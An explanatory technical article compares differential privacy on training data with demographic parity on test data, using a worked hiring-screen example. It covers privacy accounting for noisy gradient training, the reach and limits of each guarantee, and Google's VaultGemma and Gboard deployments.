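# Differential privacy on training data and demographic parity on test data: what each can and cannot promise

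## What the two guarantees say

Differential privacy and demographic parity are mathematical conditions that developers impose on software that learns from records about people. Differential privacy protects the people in those records by limiting what anyone can find out about one of them from the trained software. Demographic parity concerns the people the software is later used to make decisions about, and requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. A developer can have obligations to both sets of people. A bank's lending model, for example, learns from the confidential files of past customers and is then used to assess new ones.

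The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors defined differential privacy in 2006. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) formally defined demographic parity, which it called statistical parity, and gave several reasons not to equate it with fairness. Researchers now abbreviate both terms as "DP", which is how DP2DP got its name. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) introduced this algorithm to enforce both guarantees at once.

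A hypothetical employer uses the records of 20,000 past applicants to train a hiring screen, a model that reads an application and decides whether to pass it on to a recruiter. The training procedure satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The employer then tries the screen on held-out test data (records not used in training) from 2,000 people in group A and 400 in group B. The screen selects 600 people from group A and 120 from group B, so each group has a selection rate of 30%.

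### A limit on the training procedure

Differential privacy applies to randomised procedures, which can produce different outputs from the same data. Call the procedure M, and let M(D) stand for the model that comes out when it runs on the dataset D. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets and every set V of possible outputs,

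P[M(D) ∈ V] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ V] + δ.

V can be any set of models, such as all those that would reject a certain applicant. Changing one person's record can multiply the chance that the trained model is in V by at most e^ε, and then add at most δ. Together, ε and δ make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the factor is 1, so the record makes no difference apart from δ. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is about 2,981. Researchers call the guarantee pure differential privacy when δ = 0 and approximate differential privacy otherwise. Because D and D′ can be swapped in the formula, it limits how much the chance can fall as well as how much it can rise.

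Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates the definition with a survey about illegal drug use. Each participant secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. A drug user therefore answers yes with probability 75%, and anyone else with probability 25%. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. A "yes" doesn't prove that the person uses drugs, but with a thousand answers the analyst can subtract the expected coin-flip answers and estimate how common drug use is. Differentially private model training uses random noise instead of coin flips.

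Authors differ over what counts as a neighbour. Say and colleagues replace one record with another, keeping the dataset the same size, while Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, add one record. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so a procedure with a pure guarantee of ε = 1 for additions and removals may guarantee only ε = 2 for replacements. The employer in the example counts additions and removals.

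As Pathiraja and Reiter point out, the probabilities in the formula come from the procedure's random draws, while the data stay fixed. The guarantee therefore doesn't require the 20,000 applicants to be representative of any population or to have applied independently. The inequality must also hold for unrealistic datasets that no employer will ever collect. No amount of test data could establish this, but it can be proved from the procedure alone.

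### From ε to an attacker's odds

A budget of ε = 1 means little to an applicant who wants to know whether to worry. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) translate it into an attacker's chance of success at membership inference, which means working out from the model whether a given person's record was in the training data. The attacker might be a manager who suspects that one of her staff applied to the employer in the example. Kazan and colleagues assume that she has every other applicant's complete record and knows everything about her target except whether the target's record was in the training data.

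By Bayes' rule, her odds after seeing the model equal her odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio: the probability of this model with the record in the data, divided by its probability without. Pure differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε. If she began by giving the target's presence a probability p, she can therefore end no higher than

p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε)).

At even odds (p = 1/2), this upper bound is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. By the same reasoning, her suspicion cannot fall below 27% at ε = 1. Kazan and colleagues prove that a procedure keeps every such attacker within these bounds, for every dataset, target and starting suspicion, if and only if it satisfies pure differential privacy with that ε.

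How far an attacker's suspicion can shift depends on where it starts, as well as on ε. An attacker who begins at 10% can reach 23% at ε = 1, but Ted calculates that she can reach 94% at ε = 5. The largest possible change at ε = 1 is about 24 percentage points, from 38% to 62%.

Pathiraja and Reiter reverse the calculation for attackers who want to learn a sensitive fact about someone: the data holder first decides how far an attacker's odds may rise, then derives ε from that limit. In their example, the odds may at most double for an attacker who sees no prior link between taking part in the study and having the sensitive trait. They also note that the literature recommends ε below 1 but that practitioners often use higher values. They do so partly because a higher ε allows better accuracy. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych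 and colleagues (2025) reproduce results for an image classifier trained from scratch on a standard set of small photographs, which labelled 56.8% of images correctly at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8.

The hiring screen has δ = 10⁻⁵, so 73% is not quite a hard ceiling for it. The pure guarantee does not necessarily hold with probability 1 − δ, here 99.999%, though δ is commonly misread that way. Kazan and colleagues illustrate the gap with a workplace survey released at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. Under a pure guarantee, a manager who thinks it 50% likely that an employee answered no would end up with an estimate between 48% and 52%. With the δ added, they can establish only that the manager's estimate stays in that range with probability at least 99%.

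How small δ must be depends on the size of the dataset. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, consider a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. This is clearly not private, but changing one record shifts the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n, so the procedure meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. For 20,000 applicants, 1/n is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The employer's δ is a fifth of that, which by itself would still permit a procedure that published a random applicant's file one time in five. Kasiviswanathan and Smith find the approximate guarantee meaningful when δ is below about ε²/n, which is also 5 × 10⁻⁵ in this example. The employer's δ is below that threshold, though not by a wide margin.

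Real training procedures rarely fail in that way, and for them a single pair (ε, δ) tends to make the danger look greater than it is. Gomez and colleagues study the standard method for training private models, which adds noise at every step. They find that its protection closely matches the difficulty of deciding whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ. A budget of ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 0.27, at which an attacker starting from even odds would guess right about 55% of the time. This is an average over many attempts, and in a rare unlucky run the attacker could still become much more confident. The gap between the pair and the actual risk is larger at higher budgets. For a version of the image classifier with ε = 8, an attacker who wrongly accuses 10% of non-members can catch at most 61% of members, whereas the (ε, δ) pair alone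 would allow up to 99.95%.

In the example, 73% is the cautious reading of ε = 1, and 55% is a fair estimate of average success if the employer used the standard method. If only the pure guarantee is known, and nothing else about the procedure, only the 73% figure is justified, since *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) gives the same formula, e^ε / (1 + e^ε), as the limit on an attack's precision. Precision is the share of the attacker's accusations that are correct when members and non-members are equally common.

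### A comparison of selection rates

Demographic parity needs less machinery. Let h be a finished model, with h(X) = 1 when it selects a person with characteristics X. In a stated population, the parity gap between groups A and B is

| P(h(X) = 1 | group A) − P(h(X) = 1 | group B) |.

Each term is a selection rate, and people usually give the gap in percentage points. Exact parity means a gap of zero, but in practice an employer or regulator sets a tolerance, such as five points. The formal statement by Dwork and colleagues also covers decisions with more than two outcomes, and reduces to this gap for a yes-or-no decision. The condition has many other names in the literature, including independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness (*Machine learning fairness notions*, 2020).

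The formula doesn't use true outcomes, so the employer needs to know each applicant's group and whether the screen selected them, but not whether they would have been good at the job. Say and colleagues count this as a distinctive advantage because it lets a developer check or enforce parity with unlabelled data. The advantage is large for a hiring screen because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so any measure that depends on their performance requires guesswork.

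Demographic parity, however, is defined for a specific population and a specific model. The rates of 30% and 30% in the example describe 2,400 test records, but the employer cares about everyone who will apply. The gap in that wider population may not be zero, simply because of sampling error. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyses a company that has an outside auditor measure the gap on a limited sample, then deploys a different classifier that agrees with the audited one on that sample but behaves as the company likes elsewhere. The auditor measured the gap correctly, but for a classifier the company does not use.

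### The reach of each statement

Both definitions compare two probabilities, but the randomness comes from different sources. Differential privacy takes probabilities over the randomness in the training procedure, with the data fixed, whereas demographic parity takes them over people drawn from a population, with the model fixed. The privacy inequality has to hold for every dataset, every neighbouring dataset and every set of outputs, so it protects against any attacker, regardless of their knowledge or computing power. The parity equation has to hold only for one model and one distribution of people.

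| | Differential privacy | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A randomised training procedure, run on any possible dataset | One finished model, used on one stated population |
| Assumptions behind a claim | The procedure ran as described, and the budget accounts for every use of the records | The test sample is a random draw from the target population, the group labels are correct and the model has not changed since |
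| Source of evidence | A proof about the procedure, plus a check of the code that ran | Selection rates on held-out test data |
| Effect of a new population | None on the protection of people in the training data | The gap can grow or shrink, so someone has to measure it again |
| Can the finished model alone confirm it? | No: an unprotected procedure could have produced the same model | No: the check also needs people from the population, though not the history of training |

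As an example of the last row, suppose the employer hands over the screen as a file of numbers and asks whether it is differentially private. The question has no answer, because a procedure with plenty of noise might have produced exactly those numbers, and so might one with no noise at all. An investigator has to see the procedure. Demographic parity doesn't depend on how the screen was made, so a handwritten screen can satisfy it as well as a trained one. An investigator with access to the screen and a good sample of applicants can estimate the gap.

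If the employer uses the screen in another country, the 20,000 people in the training data keep their protection, because what happens to the model after training gives an attacker no further access to their records. But the parity gap may change on the first day. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that fairness depends on how people's outcomes are affected when someone acts on a model in a particular setting, and is not an inherent property of the model.

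### What equal selection rates leave open

Even a gap of exactly zero, known for certain in the right population, means only that the two selection rates are equal. In the earlier example, the screen selects 600 of 2,000 people from group A and 120 of 400 from group B, so both selection rates are 30%. Suppose that 30% of each group would do the job well. In group A the screen is accurate, and 540 of the 600 people it selects are suitable. In group B it selects at random, so only 36 of the 120 are suitable. A suitable person then has a 90% chance of being selected in group A but only a 30% chance in group B. For an unsuitable person, the chances are about 4% and 30%. The screen satisfies demographic parity but badly fails equalized odds, which requires true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups.

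*Machine learning fairness notions* describes the same pattern, with careful hiring of men and random hiring of women, and calls it the "laziness" of the criterion. Dwork and colleagues argue that a decision maker could deliberately select unqualified members of a group to build up a poor record that justifies turning the group away later. They also mention a milder variant at certain firms, where auditors checked that enough minority candidates got interviews, and the firms took less trouble to invite the strongest ones.

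Dwork and colleagues also describe an unintended failure. Suppose talented students in one group mostly study engineering, while those in the other mostly study finance. An organisation that recruits equally from finance graduates of both groups would maintain parity but miss the best people in the first group, because it ignored group membership. Parity between groups also does not guarantee parity between their subgroups. The 120 people selected from group B might include 110 of its 200 younger members and only 10 of its 200 older ones, while age made no difference in group A. Comparing groups A and B as a whole would not show this disparity.

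Another objection to demographic parity is that it can conflict with accuracy. Suppose the base rates of suitability for the job are 30% in group A and 20% in group B. A screen that made no mistakes would have a parity gap of ten percentage points. To close the gap at a selection rate of 30%, the employer would have to select 40 unsuitable people from group B; at 20%, it would have to reject 200 suitable people from group A. Pfohl and colleagues cite a more general result that when base rates differ, a model that predicts well for each group tends to violate demographic parity and have unequal error rates.

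How much this matters depends on where the base rates came from. If past supervisors marked group B down unfairly, part of the ten-point difference is an error in the records, and a screen that reproduced it would be accurate only relative to those records. Parity does not use those marks. It also covers proxies, because a model that is not given group membership but infers it from postcodes still shows a gap if the inference changes its decisions.

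Dwork and colleagues criticize demographic parity, but they also give an example of harm that can happen without it. In it, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A lender treats people with similar scores alike and shows low scorers an advertisement for a worse loan. A hostile lender could replace that advertisement with an insulting one, driving away most of the minority while keeping most of its other customers. Treating similar people alike does not prevent this, but a parity requirement would, because it forbids showing the insult to 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

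Dwork and colleagues prefer to define fairness by the rule that any two people who are alike for the purpose at hand should have nearly the same probability of each outcome. Differential privacy has the same form, with neighbouring datasets in place of similar people, and they present their definition as a generalisation of it. Someone has to supply a measure of how similar people are, which they count among the most challenging parts of the framework. Much of parity's appeal is that it needs no such measure. Parity is a reasonable check on whether a group gets its share of favourable decisions, but a poor way to judge whether those decisions are good.

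### Theorems about fairness, experiments on privacy

Demographic parity, like differential privacy, can have a formal guarantee. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an audit in which the auditor sets a limit on the parity gap, tests the model on a sample, and accepts it if the measured gap exceeds the limit by no more than a set margin. With a large enough sample, acceptance means that the true gap is very probably at most the limit plus twice the margin, even if the model's owner tries to cheat. For example, with a limit of five percentage points and a margin of two, the auditor could accept a measured gap of seven and be confident that the true gap is at most nine.

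Some of the theorems cover models that have not been built yet. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) deals with re-encodings of personal data that other developers will use as input. It relies on an earlier result that if a re-encoding retains little information about group membership, any model built on it has a small parity gap, whatever its task. This guarantee is closer in breadth to differential privacy, but the amount of information retained depends on the population, so the same re-encoding might reveal more about group membership in a different one.

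Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, prove a result that extends a gap measured on the training data to the population. The result requires the training records to be independent draws from that population, and it requires a limit on how closely the model depends on the particular records in its training data. They stress that a parity requirement alone does not provide that limit.

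Investigators can test a privacy guarantee by training models with and without a chosen record, attacking them, and comparing the attacker's success with what the claimed ε allows. If the attacker does better than that, the proof or the code is wrong. A failed attack proves little, since a better attacker might succeed. Gomez and colleagues report that the best calculations of ε nearly match the results of such tests, provided the tester may choose the entire training dataset, which is often a bizarre one. The US standards agency NIST has published advice on judging differential privacy claims in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025).

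The more useful distinction is in what the theorems assume. A fairness theorem of the kinds above assumes that the sample was drawn from a given population, and its "very probably" refers to the chance involved in drawing that sample. The employer has to believe that next year's applicants will resemble the 2,400 in the test, which no proof can establish. A differential privacy theorem assumes that the training code drew its noise as specified and that every use of the records was counted, but it makes no assumption about the applicants.

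## How a training procedure earns a differential privacy guarantee

The usual method goes back to *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2006), which defined differential privacy. A developer works out the most that one person's record could change a result, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) turned this idea into a practical way to train neural networks.

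### Noise on a single count

Suppose the employer wants to publish how many of its 20,000 past applicants have a criminal conviction. The true number is 1,340. Adding or removing one applicant changes it by at most 1, whoever the applicant is and whatever the other records contain. The largest possible change between neighbouring datasets, here 1, is called the sensitivity of the count and written Δ.

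The Gaussian mechanism adds a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, σ, depends on the sensitivity and the privacy budget. For ε below 1, Abadi and colleagues cite a rule equivalent to

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With Δ = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 9.7. The employer might publish 1,351, and about 95% of the time the published number will be within 19 of the true count. An attacker might know that the other applicants account for 1,339 convictions and want to learn whether the last applicant has one. A published figure of 1,351 is only 13% more likely if the true count is 1,340 than if it is 1,339. The ratio would exceed e^0.5 only if the noise were above about 46, nearly five standard deviations, and δ allows for such rare draws.

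The amount of noise does not depend on the number of applicants, so it barely affects a count of 1,340 but would obscure a count of 13 at a firm with 200 applicants.

Some quantities, such as the total of applicants' previous salaries, have no natural limit on what one person can contribute. One extremely highly paid applicant could change the total by any amount, so no amount of noise would be enough. The employer can fix this by treating every salary above $200,000 as $200,000. The total will be a little too low, but its sensitivity is now $200,000, and the employer can prove that without looking at anyone's salary.

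### Noise at every step of training

A trained screen is also a result computed from records, and Abadi and colleagues protect those records by controlling each one's influence during training. The employer could in principle train the screen normally and add noise to the finished model, but nobody has a useful general limit on how far one record can move the final parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Abadi and colleagues point out that noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless.

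Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps. In the private version, each step goes as follows.

1. The program picks a random batch, including each record independently with a small probability q.
2. For each record in the batch, it computes a gradient. This is a list with one number per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the model's error on that record rises fastest.
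3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a threshold C, the program shrinks it to length C, and otherwise leaves it alone.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divides by the expected batch size.
5. It moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction to the result, then starts again with a new batch.

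Clipping limits how much one record can change the total, as the salary cap does. For a model with two parameters and C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing one applicant can then change the total by a length of at most 1. The program has to clip each gradient separately, because if it clipped only the average, as some ordinary training programs do, one extreme record could still greatly change the result for the whole batch.

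The noise grows in proportion to C, so the choice of C doesn't affect ε, but it does affect how well the model learns. A low threshold distorts the average gradient, while a high one adds more noise. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise as a multiple of C, and developers call it the noise multiplier.

Suppose the employer uses batches that average 200 records, with C = 1 and σ = 4. After the division by 200, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.02. In a model with 1,000 parameters, the full noise vector has a length of about 0.63, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1, so a single step is quite unreliable. The model still learns because the noise points in a new direction at each step and mostly cancels out, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions.

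### Adding up the cost

Each step adds to the total privacy loss. The simplest way to bound the total is to add up the ε values and the δ values. If the employer publishes 100 counts, each with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the whole set satisfies differential privacy with ε = 50 and δ = 0.001. This rule, called basic composition, gives a valid but very loose upper bound.

The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a published result with the record and its probability without it. It varies with the noise, and for some draws it is negative, meaning that the result misleads the attacker about whether the record was included. Basic composition adds up the worst cases, as if the worst draw occurred 100 times in a row.

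Better accounting follows the whole distribution of the privacy loss. One common method measures the cost of a step by the Rényi divergence, which Say and colleagues define for two distributions with densities p₁ and p₂ as

R(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln ∫ p₁(x)^α p₂(x)^(1−α) dx.

Here p₁ and p₂ describe the output on two neighbouring datasets, and α is a number above 1 chosen by the analyst. Higher values of α give more weight to outputs that would reveal whether the record was included. For the Gaussian mechanism, R(α) is αΔ²/(2σ²). At any fixed α, R(α) for a series of steps is at most the sum of the values for the separate steps. This holds even when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, as they do in training, where every gradient depends on the current model.

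To get back to the usual budget, the analyst picks a δ and computes

ε = R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

at whichever α gives the smallest answer. For the 100 counts with δ = 10⁻⁵, the best α is about 5.6 and the total is ε = 5.5, against 50 from basic composition. The published counts are the same in both cases. The moments accountant that Abadi and colleagues introduced is essentially this method in different notation.

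Random batches reduce the privacy loss further. If q is 1%, a given applicant takes part in about one step in a hundred, and an attacker doesn't know which. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) analyses this combination of sampling and Gaussian noise. When q is small and the noise is not too low, sampling multiplies the Rényi divergence of a step by roughly q², so a rate of 1% reduces it to about a ten-thousandth. With σ = 4 and 6,300 steps, training ends with ε of about 1 if batches average 200 records, compared with about 292 if every step uses all 20,000.

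The employer can claim this reduction in privacy loss only if the program draws each batch independently at random. Many training programs instead shuffle the data once and work through it in batches of equal size, which is faster. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), describing Google's software library for private training in *JAX-Privacy*, note that this substitution hardly affects accuracy but invalidates the privacy guarantee. Analysis and practice have differed in this way since the method was introduced. Abadi and colleagues analysed independent sampling "for ease of analysis" but said that batches are formed by shuffling in practice.

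### The hiring screen's budget

Abadi and colleagues published a worked example that matches the employer's settings. With a sampling rate of 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their accountant gives ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps and 2.55 after 40,000. The best general composition theorem available to them gave 9.34 and 24.22 for the same training runs. They define neighbouring datasets as the employer does, by adding or removing one record, so the figures apply directly.

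The employer promised ε = 1, so it has to stop training after about 6,300 steps. By then the program has used each applicant's record about 63 times. The table shows the result of the Rényi calculation when only one setting changes.

| Setting (all with batches that average 200 and δ = 10⁻⁵) | ε |
|---|---|
| 20,000 records, σ = 4, 6,300 steps | 1.0 |
| Four times as many steps (25,200) | 2.0 |
| Half the noise (σ = 2) | 2.2 |
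| A quarter of the noise (σ = 1) | 5.8 |
| Twice as many records (40,000) | 0.5 |
| A quarter of the records (5,000) | 4.2 |

Adding steps raises ε fairly slowly, since ε grows only with the square root of their number. Adding records lowers ε a lot because each record is then less likely to be in any given batch. Part of that reduction comes from using each record half as often. If the employer with 40,000 records also doubled the number of steps, ε would be 0.7.

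Noise behaves less evenly. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, derived a formula that shows why. It gives μ, the distance between the two bell curves that an attacker has to tell apart, as approximately

μ ≈ (B/n) · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where B is the average batch size, n the number of records and T the number of steps. When σ is well above 1, the term in brackets is close to 1/σ², so halving the noise roughly doubles μ. Below 1 it rises very steeply.

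Bu and colleagues also trained a model on a task close to the employer's, predicting from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained it on records from 29,305 people, in batches of about 256. With σ = 0.55 and 18 passes through the data, it was right on 84.0% of held-out records, against 84.5% for a network trained without privacy. But the privacy guarantee was weak, with ε = 14.7 by the moments accountant and 10.2 by their own formula. By the same formula, ε = 1 would have required σ of about 1.6, nearly three times as much noise.

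For the same model, trained with the employer's settings, the formula by Bu and colleagues gives ε = 0.73 and the Rényi calculation gives 1.0. The formula is an approximation that becomes exact only in the limit of very many steps, and it can underestimate ε. The Rényi figure is an upper bound, so it is safer to promise. Newer accountants compute the distribution of the privacy loss numerically and get valid, tighter bounds. A tighter bound lets a developer use less noise for the same promise, which McKenna and colleagues describe as "free" utility.

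Trial runs also add to the privacy loss. If the employer trains five screens on the same applicants with the same settings and keeps the best, a simple way to account for all five is to add their ε values. This gives a total of ε = 2.3, even if the employer deletes the other four screens.

### Why the proof needs no test data

The calculation of ε does not depend on what the records contain. Clipping limits each gradient to length C, whether the record is typical, forged or nonsense. A random number generator produces the noise and selects the batches, using distributions that the developer chose and therefore knows exactly. The values of q, σ, the number of steps and δ determine ε, so the employer could calculate it before receiving any applications.

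This is why the guarantee needs no assumption about the applicants. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls all the training data except the targeted person's record. Such an attacker could make the model useless, but that person would keep the same protection. The accounting also covers an attacker who sees the noisy result of every step, although the employer releases only the final model.

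If the employer trained the screen on random numbers, ε would still be 1, and the employer would discover that the screen was worthless only by testing it on real applicants. The employer would also have to test the screen to compare selection rates, because neither clipping nor noise limits the parity gap.

### What happens after training

Once the developer hands over a model, the employer might compress it, change its cut-off score, combine it with other software or sell it to a firm abroad. None of this weakens the guarantee, because of the post-processing property. *Private training in quantum machine learning* (2026) gives the standard statement: if M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and T is any procedure that does not use the original dataset, then running T on the output of M is also (ε, δ)-differentially private.

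The proof takes one line when T involves no randomness of its own. Let V be a set of final results and let W be the set of all models that T turns into something in V. Then

P[T(M(D)) ∈ V] = P[M(D) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ W] + δ = e^ε · P[T(M(D′)) ∈ V] + δ.

The middle step follows from the definition, which must hold for every set of models, including W. If T uses randomness, the same argument works for each possible outcome of its random draws.

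The post-processing property applies to attackers as well as developers, since an attack on the model is one more computation on M's output. Bu and colleagues also apply it within training, to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients. The averages use only gradients that already contain noise, so they add nothing to the privacy loss.

Because of the post-processing property, the 20,000 past applicants also keep their protection when the employer uses the screen in another country. Lowering the cut-off score there doesn't weaken that protection either, but it could change both groups' selection rates and create a parity gap.

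The property stops applying when someone uses the records again. If the employer chose the new cut-off by looking at how the 20,000 past applicants scored, that choice would need its own noise and its own share of the privacy budget. An adjustment that uses other people's records also has to protect those people. Say and colleagues use a second dataset to adjust a finished model for demographic parity, so they add noise at that stage.

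### Two deployments at Google

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. The technical report *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The guarantee limits how much changing one sequence can affect the model, so it gives weaker protection to a person whose details appear in many sequences. In *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model's answers essentially do not reflect a fact that appeared in a single sequence, but that the model can generally supply a fact that appeared in many. They add that protecting each user would be better wherever the developer can tell which data belongs to which user.

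VaultGemma's training ran for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of only 0.61, which would be too low to keep the hiring screen within its privacy budget. The size of the training data compensated for the low noise. The data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, so even an average batch of 517,989 sequences was only about 0.004% of the total. The large batches also reduced the noise on each parameter to about a millionth of the clipping threshold, compared with a fiftieth for the employer. The developers drew the batches by independent sampling to keep them random, then padded or trimmed them to a fixed size because varying sizes slow the hardware down.

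Differential privacy still made the model much less accurate. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on a standard trivia test, while Google's Gemma 3 model of similar size, trained without it, answered 40%. The developers judge VaultGemma comparable to models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier.

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, protects a more natural unit, which is everything a user contributed. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Google Research, 2024) reports that more than 30 of the keyboard's language models had guarantees of this kind, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The post calls ε = 1 a strong guarantee and ε = 10 a reasonable one. By the formula for an attacker's odds, a pure guarantee of ε = 10 would let an attacker go from even odds to 99.995% certainty, so calling it reasonable depends on expecting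 real attacks to fall far short of that limit.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Gboard system that collects encrypted data from millions of phones and then trains on a server. It adds noise that is correlated across rounds rather than independent, and the privacy guarantee depends on how often each phone contributes and how far apart those rounds are. Under the old system, phones joined when they were charging and on WiFi. In 5,000 rounds of training for an English model, one phone could take part up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds in between. Because the new system had all the data before training, it could schedule each phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For the same privacy guarantee, it needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old system would have needed 9.54.

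Daly and colleagues report the privacy budget as zCDP, a single number that, multiplied by α, bounds the Rényi divergence. Their best model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the English model then in use, and people typed equally well with both in a live test. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the conversion above gives ε of about 4.7 and 8.3. So the paper's "3x smaller privacy budget" is correct for zCDP, but ε falls by less than half.

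The new system does not yet claim any reduction in privacy loss from random sampling, because Google's staff can see which phones' encrypted data goes into each round. But outsiders can inspect part of the proof. A phone releases its data only to programs listed in a public log, and anyone can read their code to check how it clips, adds noise and tracks privacy loss. That check relies on secure hardware to run only the listed program, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known weaknesses.

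## What lies outside a differential privacy guarantee, and how claims are tested

The employer's proof with ε = 1 limits how much more anyone can learn about a past applicant because that applicant's record was in the training data. It does not cover other harms to the applicant, or any harm to people whose records were not in the data. It also applies only to the procedure as written, and the code that ran may be different.

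### Facts that hold without the person's record

Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and an insurer then raises the premiums of a woman it knows to be a smoker. The study has cost her money, but its finding would have been the same without her record, so differential privacy doesn't prevent this harm at any value of ε. Similarly, someone who experiments with the hiring screen might discover that it gives low scores to people with long gaps between jobs, and then draw conclusions about anyone with such a gap, including people who never applied.

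Near and colleagues give a lighter example in the 2023 draft of their guidelines, which NIST finalised in 2025. If statistics show that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes, anyone can guess that a particular Joe does, even if he appears in no dataset. Statisticians once hoped for a stricter standard, under which published statistics would never help anyone guess a sensitive fact about a person. The draft cites later work showing that this standard is generally impossible to meet if the statistics are to be of any scientific use.

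### Groups and repeat applicants

Protection weakens when an attacker asks about several people at once. Removing ten people's records from a dataset takes ten steps, each to a neighbouring dataset, and each step can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^ε. Ten related people who each have a guarantee of ε = 1 therefore have only a weaker guarantee of ε = 10 as a group.

Suppose a manager knows that either all ten members of her sales team applied to the employer or none did. Under a pure guarantee of ε = 1 per person, she could go from even odds to 99.995% certainty about which is true. The employer's δ grows even faster than ε, from 10⁻⁵ for one person to about 0.13 for the group under the general formula. That is far too high for a useful promise. The standard training method protects the group better than this formula suggests, but the loss is still large. The distance μ between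 the two bell curves grows tenfold, from 0.27 to 2.7, and the manager's average rate of correct guesses can rise from 55% to 91%.

The same arithmetic applies to one person with several records. Someone who applied to the employer in four different years has four records among the 20,000, so the guarantee for that person is ε = 4, and an attacker could go from even odds to 98%. The unit of privacy is whatever the guarantee treats as a single record, such as one application or everything one person submitted. Near and colleagues consider this unit in many ways more important than ε. In one of their examples, a customer buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sells in a month. A guarantee for each sale hides whether the customer bought 610 or 611, but an attacker may still be able to tell whether the number was below 30 or above 200. Similarly, a guarantee for each taxi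 trip does not hide where a regular passenger lives.

The employer could solve this by keeping only each person's latest application, or by keeping up to four per person and adding enough noise to hide all of them together. A limit that resets every day or month is weaker because it does not hide habits that continue across periods.

### Pretraining and tuning

Developers often adapt a model that someone else has trained on a large general collection of text. The employer might take such a model, trained without differential privacy on web pages, and adapt it privately to its 20,000 application files, satisfying ε = 1 for those files. But some applicants had also put their CVs online, and the original model may have memorised them. The original model is the same whichever of the definition's two neighbouring datasets the employer uses, so the inequality does not limit what that model already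 contains. Near and colleagues similarly note that when two publications are based on the same data, protecting one does not protect the other.

Tuning means trying different settings, such as the clipping threshold or the number of steps, and keeping the ones that work best. Demelius, Kopeinik and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, stress that any form of tuning leaks additional information. This happens even though the employer releases only one model. Suppose two clipping thresholds perform almost equally well, and a single unusual applicant's record decides between them. The choice of threshold then reveals something about that applicant, and the ε of the final training run doesn't account for this leak. Developers commonly tune an ordinary model first and reuse its settings for private training. If they use the same records for both, the choice of settings has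 no privacy protection.

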